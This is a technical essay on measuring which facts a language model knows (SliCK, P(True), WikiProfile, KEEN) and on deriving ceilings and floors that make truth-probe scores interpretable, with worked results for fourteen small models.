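The last column is good evidence that the categories reflect what the model knows. The fine-tuning facts did not overlap with the test facts, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned, and it answered almost none of the Unknown questions correctly. With fewer than ten example sets, the Unknown group contained more questions that the fine-tuned model could answer correctly.

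The threshold for counting a question as WeaklyKnown rather than Unknown is very low, since one correct answer in 160 samples is enough. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 80% of the time, and guessing can reach 1% when there are few possible answers. In the training data, only 5% of questions about which country something is in were classed as Unknown, compared with 53% of questions about where someone was born. PaLM 2-S may well know more about countries, but some of that difference is probably due to lucky guesses.

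SliCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The researchers examined 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference. The share of rejected answers that are right is not the best measure of how well this grading works, even though it seems tolerable here.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) collected more than 300,000 answers from three chat models to questions about who is married to whom. They estimated that exact matching missed 80% of the right answers, even though fewer than 1% of the answers it rejected were right, because right answers were so rare. They instead used a language model as a judge, which accepted nearly all the right answers and a few wrong ones. Their prompts contained no solved examples, which may be why the chat models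 worded their answers in so many ways.

### P(True): asking the model to check an answer

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether a model recognises a correct answer. The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and records the probability the model gives to "True". Kadavath and colleagues had models check their own answers this way. To measure knowledge of a particular fact, a researcher proposes the reference answer instead.

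In the version in *Inside-Out*, the options are "correct" and "incorrect", and only the model's output scores for the letters A and B enter the calculation:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

The logit margin $z_A - z_B$ is the difference between the model's output scores for two answers. A margin of 0 gives a P(True) of 0.5.

The 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues compared P(True) with SliCK for finding unknown facts. They labelled a question unknown if the P(True) of its reference answer fell below a threshold, and tried every possible threshold. When the two methods labelled similar numbers of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of the questions selected by P(True) than of those selected by SliCK. SliCK was therefore better at finding facts that the model could not produce. The comparison was preliminary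 and favours SliCK, because SliCK and the accuracy used to judge the two methods both measure recall. A model may also do badly on P(True) because it handles the true-or-false format poorly.

A high P(True) can mislead too. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave a P(True) of 0.980 to the right answer, Volvo Buses. It gave the same score to BMW Group, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. A researcher who scored only the right answer would conclude that the model knew the fact. Researchers can avoid this mistake by also scoring wrong answers, as the ranking measure K in *Inside-Out* does.

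### Separating storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but cannot produce on demand. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

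Two of the ten questions test "encoding". The model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. It then either continues the text or answers a question that replaces the last sentence. Four questions test recall without that context. Two ask where Oasis first played (the direct question, in two wordings), and two ask who played their first gig at the Boardwalk (the reverse question). The last four are multiple-choice versions and test recognition.

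The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second language model grades the answers. With $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect answers, the grade for question $q$ is $g(q) = c_q/(c_q + i_q)$. Writing $E_f$ for the two encoding questions about fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four recall questions, the definitions are

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

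A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds once in context, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it gives a majority of correct answers to all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues also repeated the recall questions with "thinking", which lets the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Each fact gets one of five profiles. An encoded fact counts as direct recall if the model knows it without thinking, as recall with thinking if the model knows it only with thinking, and as recall failure if even thinking doesn't help. A fact that the model does not encode counts as an encoding failure, or as inference without encoding in the uncommon case where thinking produces the answer anyway.

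In tests of 13 models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet models at this level could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When they used thinking, this fell to 11–12%. Smaller models encoded fewer facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version failed to encode 23%.

The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model passed every question with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions for $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts, and all four recall questions for only $0.9^4 = 66\%$. That would leave about a third of the facts encoded but not recalled, even though every question was equally hard. In practice, a model that fails one wording will often fail the other, so the real effect is smaller.

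The recall failures also follow patterns that this kind of chance would not produce. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but 63.3% of the obscure ones. When models designed for thinking used it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The encoding test therefore seems to detect more than good guessing from context.

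GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. But when the questions were multiple-choice with four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. A model can therefore score low on recall and still recognise answers well, and a truth probe may be able to use whatever allows the model to recognise them.

### One fact under every rule

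To test these measures on Conti's birthplace, suppose a model completes one of five wordings with "Florence" and the other four with "Rome", but picks Florence when the options are Rome, Florence, Naples and Milan.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| LAMA | Known if the template happens to be the wording that works, otherwise not |
| Greedy know-rate | Known if the prompt happens to be the wording that works, otherwise not |
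| SliCK | MaybeKnown if some example sets lead to "Florence" as the greedy answer. If none do, WeaklyKnown or Unknown, depending on the 160 samples |
| P(True) | Unclear, since Florence can beat three other cities and still fall below the threshold |
| Profiling, encoding | Encoded if the original text leads to "Florence" in most responses |
| Profiling, knowledge | Not known without thinking, unless all four recall questions happen to work |
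| Multiple choice | Recognised |

SliCK varies the solved examples but keeps the wording of the question fixed, so it is less suited to this fact than it looks. The profiling researchers varied the wording and found no significant difference between sentences close to Wikipedia's and more natural ones. But they compared whole distributions of scores, so the wording can still matter for individual facts if a change raises about as many scores as it lowers.

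Picking Florence once is weak evidence that a model knows the fact, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time. WikiProfile's eight attempts give stronger evidence, because the order of the options changes each time and a model choosing at random would be right on more than half of the attempts only about 3% of the time. Repeated attempts do not rule out a systematic guess, such as always choosing the city with the most composers.

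None of these results is the true one. The most useful information is that the model produced the answer one time in five, and a yes-or-no verdict loses it. For probing, it also makes sense to test recall with the same sentence used for the probe, cut off just before the answer. Vicidomini's know-rate does this, because he built his probe's sentences by adding an answer and a full stop to CounterFact prompts. It measures whether the model can complete that particular sentence, which is less than most people mean by knowing a fact but matches the probe's input.

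### Choosing what to train the probe on

Researchers can use a measure of whether the model knows each fact to choose a probe's training statements, split its test results, or try to explain differences between scores.

Training statements should be chosen according to what the model knows. If it never learned where Conti was born, a probe trained on the Florence sentence can only fit noise or clues in the wording. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by using facts their models very likely knew. In their 2025 study, Gekhman and colleagues use a more careful procedure, which they call knowledge-aware probing. Their probe reads a question together with a proposed answer, and they identify a risk in each of the two common ways of making its training data.

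One way to get labelled answers for a probe is to pair each question's reference answer with an invented wrong one. The model often assigns low probability to invented answers, so the probe may learn to detect probability. Another way is to let the model answer and then label its answers right or wrong. Right answers then come mostly from questions the model knows, and wrong answers mostly from questions it doesn't. A probe could separate the two by detecting whether the model knows the answer to the question, without assessing the proposed answer. Such a probe couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question, such as Florence and Rome.

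The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and used those answers as the true examples. For the false examples, they sampled 200 more answers to each question at a temperature of 2, which makes errors more likely, and picked a wrong one at random. The model probably knows the fact behind both examples. They used 500 questions from each of four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author), chosen because their answers are hard to guess. Performance was nearly the same with half as many questions.

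Exact match was good enough for selecting these questions because the aim was to find enough known facts. It misses most right answers, but the answers it accepts are almost always right.

This design may not fully separate truth from probability. The true example is always the model's greedy answer, while the false one comes from deliberately random sampling, so the true one will usually be more probable. In the tests, the probe ranked answers better than the model's own probabilities did, which suggests that it learned something more than probability. But the researchers did not compare knowledge-aware training with the alternatives, so its rationale remains untested. A fairly easy test would be to train probes on all three kinds of data and compare them on the same questions.

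### Splitting the test set and comparing models

Scoring known and unknown facts separately makes a low overall score easier to interpret. A probe that does well on known facts and near chance on unknown ones is probably working. One that does badly on both is probably either weak or reading the wrong token or layer.

Facts like Conti's birthplace are hard to classify. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, applied SliCK to three models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, and dropped every fact between HighlyKnown and Unknown. They were studying fine-tuning, and this split let them see what caused forgetting. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak when they trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts, but stayed stable when they trained on known facts alone.

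The same split would suit probing, but by the EntityQuestions figures for PaLM 2-S, it would discard 40% of the facts, and the results would describe only facts at the two extremes. The remaining labels are also imperfect. Even at its peak of 93%, the Qwen model trained on the mixture missed some of the held-out HighlyKnown facts.

Splitting facts into "known" and "unknown" groups can also create differences unrelated to knowledge. A model that guesses "French" whenever it is asked for someone's mother tongue will be right about the French speakers, so the "known" group will contain too many of them. A probe that favours "French" may then score differently in the two groups. Measuring how well the wording alone predicts the labels in each group would reveal this.

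Researchers can also treat know-status as a covariate, comparing it with the probe's score without sorting facts into groups. Vicidomini does this with one know-rate per model. His data could not support a full split, because he measured recall on 200 prompts and probed 250 pairs. A more informative version would use the fraction of correct answers for each fact, such as $P_{\text{Correct}}$, and check whether the probe separates true from false more clearly as that fraction rises. This needs no cut-off, so a fact that the model gets right one time in five can be scored as 0.2. It also takes a lot of computation. SliCK needs 170 answers per question, which came to more than 15 million inference steps for the dataset that Gekhman and colleagues sorted in 2024.

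### Predicting know-status from activations

Predicting what a model knows from its activations would take less work than measuring it from behaviour. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* does this for people, places and other entities with a probe called KEEN. Gottesman and Geva gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the activations at the name's last token over three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model. KEEN takes a weighted sum of the averaged values and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the share of questions about that entity that the model will answer correctly.

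For entities not seen in training, KEEN's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy on questions about the entity, across six models. A second version, trained to predict the share of correct claims in a model-written biography, had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.77 with the measured share. The number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page was a much worse predictor, with correlations of at most 0.32 for questions and 0.36 for biographies. But page views are usually very unevenly distributed, so their logarithm might have done better.

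A correlation of 0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy. Some of the rest is noise in the measured accuracy, because each entity has only 5.3 questions on average. For an entity that the model knows half of, measured accuracy would vary by about 22 percentage points from chance alone. The more basic limitation is that KEEN gives one number per entity, so it would give the same estimate for Conti's birthplace as for his profession.

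Models often know only some facts about an entity. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B could recall some attributes but not others for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their data. They therefore trained linear probes to predict whether a model would recall a specific attribute of a football player, film, city or song. The probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. On test facts, they reached an AUC of 0.896 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.903 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.846 for Pythia 12B, but only 0.551 for Pythia 70M, a very small model.

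These scores depend on an unusual definition of recall. Tamoyan and colleagues labelled a fact "known" if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable tokens than in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if fewer were. Conti's birthplace would count as known, but so would an answer ranked 400th, which the model would almost never produce. The definition also leaves out facts whose answers fall entirely between the two bands, and these may be the hardest to predict. An AUC of 0.90 on these labels therefore doesn't mean that the probe can predict equally well which facts will pass Vicidomini's test or SliCK's.

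Neither method can find knowledge that the behavioural test missed, except when its predictions contradict its training labels. If a model has stored a fact but never produces it, KEEN's training data count it as a failure.

The probe's predictions also depend on context. For Gemma 2 2B, the probe's accuracy was 82.0% on prompts like those in training, 79.1% when an irrelevant sentence came first, 75.6% when the prompt began with a question about the fact, and 65.0% when it began with other facts about the same entity. These additions may have changed what the model could recall as well as how well the probe could read it, so a researcher who changes the prompt should measure recall again instead of reusing the old labels.

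## What ceiling applies when the model knows only some facts

No probe can read a fact that the model never learned, so the know-rate should limit how well a truth probe can score. The simplest assumption for calculating this limit is that knowledge is all or nothing. A share $k$ of the tested facts is perfectly readable from the activations, and for the others the activations contain no information about which sentence is true. The two ceilings below are an original calculation from this assumption, not a result from Vicidomini or the other papers.

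### Two ceilings

Suppose a test has equal numbers of true and false statements. At best, the probe labels every statement about a readable fact correctly and gets half of the others right by luck. Its expected accuracy is then at most

$$k \times 1 + (1-k)\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

For a know-rate of 0.32, this is 0.66.

The AUC has a higher ceiling because it compares statements about different facts. With 250 pairs and $k = 0.32$, 80 facts are readable and 170 are not. There are 250 × 250 = 62,500 comparisons between a true statement and a false one. In 170 × 170 = 28,900 of them, both statements are about unreadable facts, and the probe earns half a point on average. It can win the other 33,600 if it ranks the readable true statements at the top, the readable false ones at the bottom and everything else in between. That makes 48,050 points out of 62,500, an AUC of 0.769. In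 general,

$$\text{AUC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-k)^2}{2}$$

A model that knows only half of the facts therefore allows an AUC as high as 0.875.

This ceiling is generous, because it needs the probe to give middling scores to statements about facts the model doesn't know. Suppose the probe instead scores those statements as confidently as the others, so that half of them look true and half look false, regardless of which are true. A readable true statement then beats the unreadable false statements that look false, but only ties on average with those that look true. It earns 0.75 points per comparison instead of 1, and the same goes for readable false statements. The best possible AUC becomes

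$$k^2 + 2k(1-k)\times 0.75 + (1-k)^2 \times 0.5 = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

which is 0.66 again for $k = 0.32$.

### Fourteen models against the ceiling

Vicidomini's probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.854 on CounterFact, well above 0.769. Solving the AUC formula for $k$ gives the smallest share of readable facts that would allow a score of $A$:

$$k \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

For an AUC of 0.854, the required share is 0.46. He measured a know-rate and a probe AUC for 14 small models, so each can be compared in the same way. The know-rates in the table come from his counts out of 200 prompts, and the ceilings and required shares are calculated from the formulas.

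| Model | Know-rate | AUC ceiling | Probe AUC | Readable share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.5% | 0.737 | 0.762 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 0.769 | 0.854 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 0.808 | 0.882 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 31.5% | 0.765 | 0.848 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 39.5% | 0.817 | 0.883 | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.0% | 0.795 | 0.831 | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.5% | 0.835 | 0.903 | 56% |
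| OLMo-2-1B | 33.0% | 0.776 | 0.644 | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.5% | 0.792 | 0.875 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 34.5% | 0.785 | 0.883 | 52% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31.0% | 0.762 | 0.831 | 42% |
| Phi-2 | 37.5% | 0.805 | 0.759 | 31% |
| Granite-1B | 26.0% | 0.726 | 0.806 | 38% |
| Granite-3B | 34.0% | 0.782 | 0.832 | 42% |

Twelve of the 14 probes exceed their ceiling, some by small amounts. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of an AUC from 250 pairs at about 0.022, and the error in a know-rate from 200 prompts adds about as much uncertainty to the ceiling, so the difference between the two has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Nine probes exceed their ceiling by more than twice that, while those for Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Granite-3B do not. The nine results are not independent, because the facts come from the same collection and the prompts were probably the same for every model. An unusually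 hard set of 200 prompts would lower all the ceilings.

It is surprising that so many probes beat the ceiling, since unknown facts should also make a probe harder to train. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that the labels in a truth dataset record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. If two thirds of the training labels were noise for that reason, a probe fitted to 400 statements would probably fall well short of its ceiling.

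OLMo-2-1B is the clearest exception. Its probe scored 0.644 and TinyLlama's scored 0.831, even though OLMo's know-rate is slightly higher (33% against 31%). OLMo may hold the information at another token or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or its know-rate may include more lucky guesses than TinyLlama's.

### Why a probe might beat its ceiling

The know-rate may be too low. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 64 of the 200 prompts, and a share of 46% would be 92, so the model would need to know 28 of the 136 facts it missed. That is about one in five, which is plausible because the test allowed only one greedy attempt of eight tokens. Asking for each fact in several wordings would show whether the know-rate rises to 46%.

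Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one, as Calderon and colleagues found with reverse questions, and the probe's sentences already contain an answer. A test of recognition on CounterFact would compare the probabilities that the model gives to the true and false answers after the same prompt. If the model always picks correctly when it knows the fact and guesses otherwise, it picks the true answer in a share $a = (1+k)/2$ of the pairs, so $k = 2a - 1$. Qwen2.5-1.5B would need to be right in 73% of pairs. It already produces 32% of the answers unaided, so it would only need to be right on about 60% of the rest.

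Knowledge can also be partial, contrary to the all-or-nothing assumption. A model may have learned that Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was Italian without learning that he was born in Florence. It could then reject Lyon as his birthplace but not Rome. Suppose the probe reaches an AUC of $u$ when it compares true and false statements about facts that the model can't produce. The ceiling becomes

$$\text{AUC} \le 1 - (1-k)^2(1-u)$$

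With $k = 0.32$, a score of 0.854 requires $u$ to be at least 0.68. That would be a modest score for facts the model partly knows. To test for partial knowledge, a researcher could pair each true statement with a close wrong answer and a more distant one. If the model has narrowed the answer down without knowing it, the probe should do much better on the distant ones.

Finally, the probe may be detecting plausibility. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may know where she was born, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. The researchers examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL, an older language model, completes correctly, which earlier research had used as examples of things the model knows. They judged that the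 model probably relied on such cues for 510 of them (42%), and that it was unlikely to have memorised 365, because few people had viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages. The two groups may overlap.

Lucky or stereotyped completions inflate the know-rate, but this mostly changes what the excess over the ceiling means rather than making it worse. If a name makes the right answer look plausible, the probe can use the same cue to classify the statement correctly, even though the model doesn't know the fact. The ceiling is too low only if plausibility also helps on facts that the model fails to produce, for instance when it finds Sweden more plausible than Japan but continues the sentence with "a small town".

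Invented people provide a good test of whether a truth probe is responding to plausibility. Saynova and colleagues put generated names into sentence templates and kept the answers that a model ranked in its top three for at least five paraphrases. The model could not have memorised anything about these people, but it still gave consistent answers. They also found that different parts of the network mattered for these answers than for recalled facts. A truth probe could be tested on the same material. If it scores "was born in Sweden" above "was born in Japan" for an invented person with a Swedish-sounding name, it is responding to plausibility.

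| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The know-rate is too low | Ask for each fact in several wordings | The know-rate reaches about 46% |
| Recognition is easier than recall | Compare the probabilities of the two answers | The model prefers the true answer in at least 73% of pairs |
| Knowledge is partial | Vary how close the wrong answer is | The probe does much better with distant wrong answers |
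| The probe reads plausibility | Use invented subjects | The probe still favours the stereotyped answer |

(The figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

All four tests are more informative if the researcher also scores the probe separately on the facts that the model doesn't produce. If the probe scores 0.7 on them, instead of the 0.5 that the all-or-nothing assumption predicts, the assumption is wrong. Scoring the probe on these facts again, after removing those that the model can recognise or produce in another wording, would show how much each explanation contributes.

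The explanations can all be partly right, and none of them requires strong assumptions. A probe score above a ceiling based on the know-rate is therefore weak evidence that the model has hidden knowledge. It is better evidence that testing the model with one greedy completion underestimates the information a probe can read from it.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Plausibility raises the score a probe can reach without any knowledge of the particular fact, so interpreting a score requires a floor as well as a ceiling. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a general method for using both.

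The method starts with a target $T$, which is the quantity the probe tries to predict. The researcher then declares some restricted information $O$, such as the wording of a sentence, and the full information $I$ that the model receives. Garg works mainly with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that a prediction accounts for. The floor and ceiling are the best $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from $O$ and from $I$:

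$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

Here $\text{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that remains in the target once $O$ is known. The headroom is the distance between the two, $\Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$. If a probe on the activations $H$ scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

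$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

No probe can score above the true ceiling on average, because the model computes its activations from $I$ and cannot add information about the target. A probe can easily score below the floor, and its score is evidence of something beyond $O$ only if it is above the floor.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies of the same effect. Each study has a reported effect and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures the noise from its limited sample. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the model is not given. The best weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, and the probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The floor uses only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also uses the reported effects,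 whose scatter helps to estimate $\tau^2$. Both could be calculated exactly because the data were artificial.

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe $R^2$ | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Much noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |

On the noisier studies, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the model's prediction error rose by a factor of 12 to 15. The ceiling on the score fell too, and the probe recovered about the same share of what was available, so the lower score doesn't show that the model's internal representation had broken down.

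Headroom, the gap between the floor and the ceiling, can shrink because the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input contains less information about that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by 0.08, so most of the lost headroom came from less informative inputs.

Different floors can also make probe scores differ widely when the shares of headroom recovered are similar. Garg applied the method to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but simple technical measurements alone gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered much closer shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

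Vicidomini's probes score lower on CounterFact than on common facts, and this drop is ambiguous in the same way. A lower ceiling for CounterFact would suggest that the model knows fewer of those facts, rather than that the probe is worse at detecting what the model knows.

### Which ceiling to use for truth

Garg sets the ceiling for truth to 1, because the statement and the state of the world together determine whether the statement is true. That is reasonable for measuring how well any system could judge the statement, but too high for measuring how well a probe reads a particular model that has learned only some of the facts. Garg notes that this ceiling can only lower the share recovered.

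Applying the same formula to AUC, with 0.5 as the floor, shows how much the choice of ceiling matters. The probe on OLMo-2-1B recovers 29% of the headroom with a ceiling of 1, and 52% with the ceiling of 0.776 from its know-rate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures are 71% and 132%. A share well above 100% means the ceiling is wrong, so a ceiling based on recall is not a safe replacement for 1, at least until someone has measured what the model can recognise. Reporting both figures would give readers a sense of the range.

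### What the wording gives away

Garg trained classifiers on the short sequences of letters and words in each statement, without any language model, to find the floor for truth-probe accuracy. Most of the datasets came from Marks and Tegmark. Half of the statements were true, so chance accuracy was about 0.50.

| Statements | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.46 |
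| The same, negated | 0.45 |
| Facts about companies | 0.53 |
| CounterFact | 0.53 |
| Common claims | 0.62 |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 0.65 |
| One number is larger than another | 0.99 |
| One number is smaller than another | 0.97 |

The low floor for cities suggests that Marks and Tegmark's balancing of the false answers worked. The figure for Spanish words is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.76. For the number comparisons, the wording alone is almost enough to tell true statements from false ones, presumably because a number that begins with "ninety" is usually the larger of the two. A probe trained and tested on those statements therefore reveals very little about the model, even if it scores well.

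The results for transfer between topics are much stronger evidence. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on the Spanish words, while the published probes trained on the same comparisons scored 0.97. Even with the ceiling at 1, that gain is 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and the ceiling. A wording classifier trained on the city statements and their negations scored 0.50 on negated Spanish statements, while the probes on the two LLaMA-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99.

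When transfer fails, the errors can also show what a probe has learned. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same cues pointed to the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, which suggests it had learned much the same cues. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. Garg does not calculate a share of the headroom in such cases, because a floor far below chance is not a sensible starting point.

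For some published probes, a baseline already scores so high that the probe has very little room to beat it. One set of probes identified a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's wording classifiers reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, in which language models had played users with those attributes. The model may still represent its users, but these conversations can't show that it does. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a less extreme case. Its probe scored 0.962 at judging whether a candidate answer was valid, and a baseline given only the candidate scored 0.817. The candidate alone was therefore enough to achieve about two thirds of the probe's advantage over chance.

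The floor of 0.53 for CounterFact implies that simple patterns in the wording explain little of the 0.854 score for Qwen2.5-1.5B. That score could still reflect how plausible the statements are. Garg's classifier can connect "Lindgren" with Sweden only if its training statements include similar names, whereas a language model has learned many such associations from its training text, and a probe can use them. A floor that accounted for plausibility would therefore probably be higher than 0.53.

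When no single baseline is obviously right, Garg recommends reporting several, each containing more information than the last, and declaring them before looking at the probe's scores. For CounterFact, the first baseline could use the answer word alone, the second could add the rest of the sentence, and the third could add a measure of how strongly the model associates that answer with names of the same kind.

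### Statements that no model could know

A more direct approach is to apply the probe to statements the model cannot know anything about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Besides true and false statements, each dataset includes statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." For the model, these should count as neither true nor false. The cities dataset alone has 1,752 of these statements, half of them negated.

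They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of their probes were trained only to separate true statements from false ones. To let these probes abstain, they used conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set thresholds so that the set of labels a probe outputs contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contained only "true" or only "false", that was the probe's answer. If it contained both labels or none, they counted the statement as "neither".

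The probes often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence instead of abstaining. In some cases they did the same at words like "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence had made any claim. A high score for one statement is therefore poor evidence that the model knows the fact, even if the probe has an excellent AUC on facts the model does know.

This finding may also lower the ceiling, because the probe can reach an AUC of 0.769 at $k = 0.32$ only if it gives middling scores to statements about unknown facts. If it treats real but unknown facts as it treats Staakess, the highest AUC it can reach is closer to 0.66. The score of 0.854 is then even harder to reconcile with a know-rate of 32%, which strengthens the case that many of the facts Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to produce were partly readable.

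Probes trained on all three classes did substantially better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models have a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false. If that signal also responds to real facts that a model hasn't learned, it could be used to estimate $k$ from the activations. But it might only detect unfamiliar words. Both "Staakess" and "Marbate" are new to the model, whereas a CounterFact sentence about a minor historical figure usually ends with a familiar word such as "French". The researchers say that the invented statements need further validation as a substitute for missing knowledge.

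*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) helps to separate the two possibilities by dividing the "neither" statements into those about fictional things, which a model has probably read about, and those about invented things, which it has not. A signal for missing truth should respond to both kinds of statement, while a signal for unfamiliarity should respond mainly to those about invented things.

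Neither kind of statement can provide an AUC, because an invented city has no correct country. Statements about real events after the end of a model's training data would solve this, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest such data for future work. Suppose a probe is tested on minimal pairs about the winners of later elections, with familiar candidates in both sentences. The model cannot have learned the results, so knowledge of them could not contribute to the score. If the probe still scored 0.65, for example because favourites tend to win, that would be a floor for plausibility on similar statements. It would also give a value for $u$ in the formula for partly readable facts.

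### The reliability ceiling

Researchers can also try to exclude facts a model doesn't know, as Vicidomini does when he compares how different models arrange their knowledge. For each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as mother tongue or manufacturer, he computes a truth axis from 60 pairs. He then measures the angle between every two axes, which gives a table of similarities for each model, and correlates the tables of different models.

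Noise limits how well two such tables can agree. Suppose two measurements, $X_A$ and $X_B$, both equal the same underlying quantity $S$ plus independent errors. The reliability $r$ of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from $S$, and repeating the measurement gives an estimate of it. The errors don't contribute to the covariance, which is just $\text{Var}(S)$, so

$$\text{corr}(X_A, X_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(X_A)\,\text{Var}(X_B)}} = \sqrt{r_A r_B}$$

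Measurements with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 can't be expected to correlate above 0.85, even if they measure the same thing. Vicidomini estimated each model's reliability by building its table four times, each from a different random sample of pairs, and correlating the results. He divided the observed agreement between two models by the ceiling set by their reliabilities. The corrected agreement averaged 0.798 over all 91 pairs of models. The correction is useful, but it also magnifies noise when the ceiling is low.

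A reliability ceiling depends on how repeatable the measurements are, while Garg's ceiling depends on how much the input reveals about the target. Both can matter for a truth probe. Suppose a researcher correlates the probe's score difference for each fact with the share of prompts on which the model gets that fact right. If those two measurements have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.65, so an observed 0.5 would be a fairly strong result.

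### The knowledge gate

The reliability of OLMo-2-1B over all 33 relations was 0.586. Vicidomini attributes this to relations that the model doesn't know, whose axes would be estimated from noise. His remedy, the knowledge gate, keeps a relation only if its axis separates true from false statements with an AUC above 0.6. Thirteen of OLMo's relations passed, and its reliability rose to 0.905. The reliability ceiling for OLMo paired with Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.71 to 0.89. The gate hardly changed the reliability of some other models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, kept 24 relations, and its reliability rose from 0.871 to 0.877.

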